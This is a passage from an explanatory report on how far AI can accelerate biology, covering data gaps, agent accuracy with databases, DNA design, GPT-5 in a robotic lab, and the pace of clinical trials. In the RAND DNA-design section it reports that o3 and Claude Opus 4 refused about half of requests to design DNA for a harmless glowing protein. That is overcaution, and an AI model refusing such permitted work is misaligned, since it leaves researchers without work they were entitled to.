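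Many existing measurements are hard to combine. Teran lists inconsistent methods, missing descriptions of how experiments were done, and batch effects, which are differences caused by the day, the equipment or the laboratory instead of the biology. If one laboratory supplies all the data on healthy cells and another all the data on diseased cells, a model may learn to tell the laboratories apart and appear to have learned to recognize the disease. It then fails on cells from a third laboratory, and more data from the first two doesn't help.

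Researchers also rarely publish their failures. If a hundred laboratories try a method and only the five that succeed publish, a model trained on their papers would learn that the method always works, and couldn't learn which conditions made it fail in the other 95. This is mostly not a problem for protein structures, because a failed attempt to measure a structure leaves a gap in the archive but doesn't make the other entries misleading.

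Published data also come mostly from a few organisms and common proteins, so models are weakest on the unfamiliar cases where a discovery would be most valuable. NTI adds that researchers still collect most large data sets to answer their own scientific questions, and rarely choose the samples that would improve a model most.

In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed missing data as one of five bottlenecks. The others were the speed of the outside world, the inherent complexity of some systems, constraints from human institutions, and the laws of physics. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, for instance, and researchers running a clinical trial have to wait to see what happens to the patients. On this view, a more intelligent AI would learn more from each experiment but would still need experiments.

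Amodei nevertheless expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. One reason was that a small number of discoveries have driven much of the field, and people could have made some of them much earlier. One of his examples was CRISPR, because about 25 years passed between the first sighting of the repeats and the development of the editing tool. This supports the idea that existing data contain overlooked discoveries, but the argument is selective because we forget the many oddities that led nowhere.

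The experts Teran interviewed disagreed about whether existing data are enough. One thought that "we have all the data points we need" and lack only something clever enough to connect them, while others thought current data too messy and incomplete for a transformative leap. AlphaFold supports the first view where the data are clean and each example has a definite answer. It offers little support elsewhere, because no earlier case shows a model extracting reliable answers from data that don't contain them.

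### Databases that agents struggle to use

In a June 2026 essay on Anthropic's website, Luebbert, who develops software for tracking viruses, argues that agents advanced faster in coding than in biology partly because programmers had already built what agents need. Software has standard formats and well-documented ways for programs to exchange information, and tests quickly show whether a change works. Biological data are spread over many databases with different conventions, and much of the filtering requires a person to click through a website. Biology also offers few tasks that are both easy to verify and meaningful, which limits reinforcement learning.

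Luebbert and colleagues measured the problem with 120 requests for virus sequences from a public database, whose correct results they had counted by hand. Agents working alone averaged between 16.9% and 91.3% accuracy, depending on the model. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, one of the older models, the same request for Ebola sequences three times, it returned 106, 15 and 5 sequences, while the correct number was 266.

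Such errors can ruin all the analysis that follows. The estimated origin of the 2014 outbreak was January of that year when calculated from the complete set of sequences, but 1922 when calculated from one of Claude's incomplete sets.

The researchers then gave the agents a tool that retrieves the sequences the same way every time. Every agent's accuracy rose above 90%, and the best reached 99.7%. For the weakest agent, the tool brought a larger gain than most new models do, without any new biological data. Newer models had already improved a lot on their own, and Luebbert thinks the tool may soon add little to their accuracy. A gap in biotech skill caused by awkward databases can therefore close quickly, and perhaps abruptly.

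Analysis of biological data has improved quickly as well. NTI described progress up to the beginning of April 2026 as steady and incremental, but added a note on the models released later that month. On BioMysteryBench, Anthropic's test of biological data analysis, Mythos Preview solved 30% of the problems that a panel of experts had failed to solve. The result is striking for a field that supposedly lacks data, although the problems include the data and models only have to interpret it.

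### Which skills existing data can teach

Data can raise a question without containing the answer. A DNA database holds billions of sequences, but for most of them no one has recorded what they do. Doubling the number of sequences gives a model more examples of what evolution has kept and twice as many unusual sequences to find, but it doesn't double the number of measured functions.

| Skill | What existing data provide | Likely speed of learning |
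|---|---|---|
| Predicting the shape of a typical protein | Many clean examples with answers | Already fast |
| Finding unusual genes in databases | Billions of sequences, few with known functions | Fast |
| Retrieving and reanalysing published data | The data, in awkward formats | Fast once agents have good tools |
| Designing proteins that attach to a target | Structures, but each design needs a test | Fast on the computer, slower to confirm |
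| Predicting how a cell responds to a new drug | Scattered results under different conditions | Slow without new measurements |
| Establishing what a newly found enzyme does | Clues from related systems | Requires experiments |

The rows marked fast cover much of biotechnology, so the claim that the necessary data do not exist is too broad. It is much more accurate for skills that depend on how living systems respond to something new. Even for those skills, missing data may be less of a barrier than it seems, since a model could combine weak evidence from many papers or use physics to go beyond its examples. Teran considers the use of physics promising for individual molecules. For whole cells, researchers are building early "virtual cell" models from experiments that disrupt cells and record the results, and the quality of those records remains the main limit.

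Outsiders also get different kinds of warning about the two groups of skills. When the data already exist, the next large gain may depend on a new method that could be invented at any time, and the size of the database doesn't help predict when. When progress depends on new measurements, outsiders can follow the experiments as they accumulate, but only if the results are public, and increasingly they are not. NTI reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company related to Google DeepMind, attributed large gains in its newest system partly to private data, and that Pfizer has agreed to let the developers of Boltz train models on Pfizer's private data. Progress built on private data, like progress in unreleased models, could look like a jump to outsiders.

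## DNA design and robotic laboratories: skills that need new experiments

When the data needed to learn a skill don't exist, someone has to run experiments to produce them. AI models can now design these experiments, and robots can carry out some of them. In principle, a model could learn biology this way by trial and error, much as reasoning models learned mathematics and programming.

### One missing rule in DNA design

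Before a model can learn from experiments, it has to produce designs that work in a laboratory. RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) tested whether eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could do this. One task was to design DNA for a harmless protein that glows green. Machines that make DNA produce only short pieces, so the models had to split the gene into pieces that would join up correctly. A design passed only if it met every requirement, including an expert's review.

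*Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that models released before GPT-5, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, repeatedly broke the same rule about how the DNA pieces must match. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the rule and reliably passed.

With such all-or-nothing marking, a model that breaks only this one rule fails, and learning the rule is enough for it to pass, even without a jump in general ability. On METR's chart, GPT-5 was only about a month further ahead of the old trend than o3, which was released four months earlier.

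Repeated attempts also don't close a gap of this kind. OpenAI's agents could make an unlikely proof likely by trying many approaches, because different attempts fail for different reasons, but a model that is missing a rule will break it however many times it tries. A single correction fixes every design at once, and here it would have taken only a few lines of code. A user who knew the rule could have got working designs from the older models without waiting for GPT-5.

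The older models were closer to success than their scores suggest. RAND found that all eight produced biologically coherent pieces of DNA in some attempts. Researchers made one of o3's designs in a laboratory, and the bacteria that received it glowed green under ultraviolet light. The agent's laboratory instructions needed only minor changes. o3 and Claude Opus 4 also refused about half of the requests for this harmless protein, so counting refusals as failures would underestimate these two models further.

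Forecasters would have had no warning from the pass rate alone. If they had also seen which requirement each model failed, they would have known that a single rule stood in the way, but not when a model would learn it. The study tested design, not bench work, where Hong and colleagues had found no clear benefit from AI for novices.

### GPT-5 in a robotic laboratory

Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, runs a laboratory in which robots do most of the physical work. OpenAI connected GPT-5 to the laboratory and gave it the task of reducing the cost of making a protein by cell-free protein synthesis. This method uses the contents of broken-open cells, mixed with DNA and other ingredients, instead of living cells.

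Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a cycle with four steps:

1. GPT-5 chose the mixtures for a batch of plastic plates, each with 384 tiny wells.
2. A checking program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out.
3. The robots combined the ingredients, left them to react for about 20 hours and measured how much protein each well had made.
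4. GPT-5 analysed the results and designed the next batch.

The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. Michael Jewett, the bioengineer whose laboratory set that record, told Scientific American that the new result was "a pretty big deal".

The $422 figure comes from small tubes that staff filled by hand in a follow-up to the robots' search. In the robots' plates, where less oxygen reaches the mixture, the same recipe made about a tenth as much protein per litre.

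Judging by the paper's figures, roughly half of the saving came from a higher yield (3.04 grams per litre instead of 2.39) and half from a cheaper mixture (about $1,280 a litre instead of $1,676). About four-fifths of the reduction in the mixture's cost came from using less cell extract and less DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. The researchers normally kept those two amounts fixed and let GPT-5 vary the rest. GPT-5's main contribution was therefore finding combinations of the cheaper ingredients that gave a high yield.

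### What people did, and the largest gain

People chose the problem, the goal and the limits of the search, according to Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). They also wrote the robots' programs, prepared and loaded the materials, and bought many of the extra ingredients that GPT-5 proposed.

Ginkgo's staff also had to make the measurements more reliable. In the first round, results for the same mixture often varied by more than 40%, a problem recorded in GPT-5's notes. The staff changed how they prepared several ingredients, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. Without that work, it would have been hard for GPT-5 to distinguish better mixtures from those that scored well by chance.

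The largest gain came in the fourth round. Just before that round, staff switched to a better DNA template and improved the cell extract. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer, data-analysis software, more detailed measurements and Jewett's paper describing the record to beat.

These changes happened together, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain each one caused. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* makes the same point. Retesting the best earlier recipes with the new materials would give a good estimate of how much the materials contributed. Their contribution may be large, since a better cell extract can raise the yield of many recipes, including ones GPT-5 had already found. A chart of cost by round would show a jump in the fourth round, even though the model was GPT-5 throughout.

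Jewett told Nature that the winning recipe was "broadly similar" to his own, and that it was difficult to know how much his laboratory's work had helped. However, GPT-5 showed some evidence of independent insight. Before it had access to the paper, it suggested replacing one expensive group of ingredients with a cheaper form, a change that had been central to Jewett's savings.

GPT-5 also made few serious mistakes that reached the robots. Only 2 of the 480 plates in the six rounds had fundamental design flaws. But the researchers had asked for twice as many designs as they needed, because some would fail the automatic check.

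It is unclear how widely the result applies. When the team tried to make twelve other proteins with one of the new recipes, only six were produced in amounts large enough to detect with a standard laboratory test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that the work covers one protein and one system, and that the practical details still need experienced operators.

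### A 79-fold gain in cloning

OpenAI had tried a simpler version two months earlier, with people instead of robots doing the lab work. *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard cloning procedure, in which scientists join pieces of DNA and put them into bacteria that copy them. Scientists at Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, tested the changes. The final procedure produced 79 times as many confirmed clones as the standard one from the same amount of DNA.

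Most of this gain came from testing one good suggestion, and little came from learning over several rounds. GPT-5 improved the DNA-joining step 2.6-fold over five rounds, using the results of each round in the next. For the step that puts DNA into the bacteria, it made 13 suggestions in a single round. The best, a simple change in how to handle the bacteria, brought a 36-fold improvement. Other researchers had already reported a similar idea.

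Noise was also a problem here, because the scientists measured each of the 44 variants of the joining step only once during the search. If all 44 were equally good and each measurement had a random error of 20%, the highest reading would typically be about 44% above the average by chance. When the team retested the top eight, many showed smaller effects than before. The 79-fold figure is more reliable because it comes from three repeat experiments.

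The team also tried one of GPT-5's early variants of the procedure on a robot. The improvement over the standard procedure was almost as large as when people did the work, but the robot produced about a tenth as many colonies of bacteria with either procedure. That yield is enough for comparing the two procedures but much less useful to someone who needs the product.

### Whether models learn from the results

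A better test of learning is to hide the results from a model and see whether it does worse. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) did this for CRISPR screens, large experiments in which researchers alter many genes to find the ones that affect a trait. The models chose what to test next, either with or without the results of earlier rounds. Models from several families did better when they could see those results, whereas earlier research had found that several AI agents largely ignored such feedback. A system trained specifically to use the feedback still did better than the general models, so there is probably room for improvement.

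Google has since shown agents improving over three rounds of real experiments. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026), the agents designed aptamers, short strands of DNA that attach to a particular protein. Each round tested about 1,000 designs and took about ten days. The table gives the share of newly designed strands that attached to the intended protein.

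| Target protein | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin | 0% | 26.0% | 42.1% |
| Myoglobin | 10.2% | 3.7% | 33.5% |

None of the random strands that the researchers included for comparison succeeded in any round.

The thrombin designs failed in the first round largely because the ends of each strand interfered with its middle. As in RAND's study, correcting one flaw raised the success rate from zero to a substantial level. But Google also replaced the original AI system with a better-equipped one after the first round, so the new tools may explain part of the gain.

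The recovery with myoglobin is clearer evidence of learning. In the second round, most of the strands that attached to myoglobin also attached to other proteins, which made them much less useful. Without human help, the agents found from the data that nearly all of these strands belonged to one structural family. They switched most of the next batch to other shapes, and the success rate rose ninefold.

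The rates include any reliable attachment, however weak. In follow-up tests on eight of the thrombin strands, those that attached strongly were adapted from sequences in the scientific literature, and the entirely new ones attached only weakly.

### How many attempts fit into six months

The Ginkgo experiments produced almost 150,000 data points in six months, or about 34 an hour. The robots tested about 36,000 different mixtures, most of them four times to reduce noise.

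Suppose a model takes ten minutes to make one attempt at a programming task, including running the tests, and works day and night. One copy would make about 26,000 attempts in six months, somewhat fewer than the robotic laboratory. But a developer can run many copies at once, and a thousand would make 26 million attempts, more than 700 times as many as the laboratory. If each attempt took an hour, the thousand copies would still make 4.4 million.

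The difference is even greater in the number of rounds, meaning how many times a model can try to improve on its previous results. The table assumes that each round starts as soon as the last one ends.

| Work | Time per round | Rounds in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Programming task, as assumed above | 10 minutes | 26,000 |
| Cell-free protein synthesis, reaction time alone | 20 hours | 220 |
| OpenAI's cloning experiment | 1 to 2 days | 90 to 180 |
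| Google's aptamers | about 10 days | 18 |
| Designed proteins, usual method | 3 to 6 weeks | 4 to 8 |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo, as it happened | about a month | 6 |

Large batches can make up for some of the missing rounds, because a laboratory can test many independent ideas at once. They help less when each idea depends on the last result. An improvement that requires ten discoveries, each of which makes sense only after the one before, takes at least ten rounds, however many wells the robots can fill.

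The table also shows how much time better organisation might save. A round at Ginkgo took about 36 times as long as the reaction. The rest of the time went on preparing materials, waiting for machines, running large batches and fixing problems. The last three rounds took two months in total, so the work was already speeding up.

Smith and colleagues say the laboratory can produce enough data for reinforcement learning. It may well produce enough results, but they all concern variations on one problem. Developers train models on a huge range of programming tasks, which probably helps their skill carry over to new tasks. A laboratory would likewise have to supply many different biological problems, each with its own materials and a reliable way to measure success.

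### Delays that automation does not remove

Some biological processes take a long time even with perfect equipment. Many human cell lines double about once a day, so a culture takes about ten days to grow a thousandfold. Animal studies are slower. A standard test of whether a drug causes cancer in rats takes about two years, because researchers have to wait for tumours to appear.

Clinical trials take longest. Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug meant to treat a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to find the protein it targets, TNIK. The company's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) that AI has taken it from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but that after that it moves at the same pace as everyone else.

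The first patient in the final, Phase III trial received the drug on 9 September 2026. The trial's lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects three to four years from the start of this phase to approval under favourable conditions, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). The company's timetable divides roughly as follows:

- 26 months to recruit 320 patients, until November 2028;
- 13 months until the first results, since each patient takes the drug or a placebo for a year;
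- 3 months to prepare an application for approval;
- 6 months for regulators to decide.

Recruitment takes more than half of the time, and adding hospitals could shorten it, but not the year that each patient spends in the trial. Insilico identified TNIK at the end of 2019, so the whole process would take almost eleven years. Eliminating an 18-month AI stage would save about 14% of that.

These delays affect some skills much more than others. A model can learn to design molecules that attach to a protein without waiting for drug approvals. But to learn which of those molecules help patients, it needs results from patients, and it gets only one round of those every few years. Making DNA or a protein in a laboratory involves no patients, so clinical delays are no reason to expect slow progress there.

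### Parallel experiments and simulation

The usual reply is that much of the remaining delay is not biological. Laboratories can run more experiments at once, work through the night and test only the most promising ideas. Access to robotic laboratories is also getting easier. R&D World reports that in March 2026 Ginkgo opened a service where a scientist describes an experiment in plain language and immediately receives a price for having robots run it.

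AI companies are building their own laboratories. Anthropic has one in the San Francisco Bay Area and wants Claude to direct robots there with limited human help, according to a Reuters report in Business Standard, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said in September 2026 that using AI to automate laboratory work was still in its "very early innings". He expects real experiments to remain the final test "for a while".

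Simulation could save more time than robots, because a good enough simulation replaces the experiment. Aptamer simulations are not yet close to good enough. Cutts and colleagues checked whether twelve measures from existing software could have predicted which of their third-round myoglobin designs would work. They scored each measure by the chance that it ranks a successful design above an unsuccessful one, so guessing scores 50%. Ten of the twelve scored 52% or less. The best scored 76%, but it predicts only whether a strand will fold cleanly and does not take the target protein into account. It could save money by removing poor designs before a round, but it could not choose a strand for a particular protein.

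The researchers attribute the poor predictions partly to a shortage of measured structures for DNA and RNA. Experiments like theirs could ease such shortages, since each round adds about a thousand labelled examples, including the failures that scientists rarely publish. AlphaFold 2 became possible after biologists had collected enough protein measurements. If robotic laboratories can collect enough measurements of other molecules in a few years instead of fifty, simulation could replace many of the slow rounds in the table. Collecting enough data on how drugs affect patients would be much harder, because each example takes a year or more to produce.
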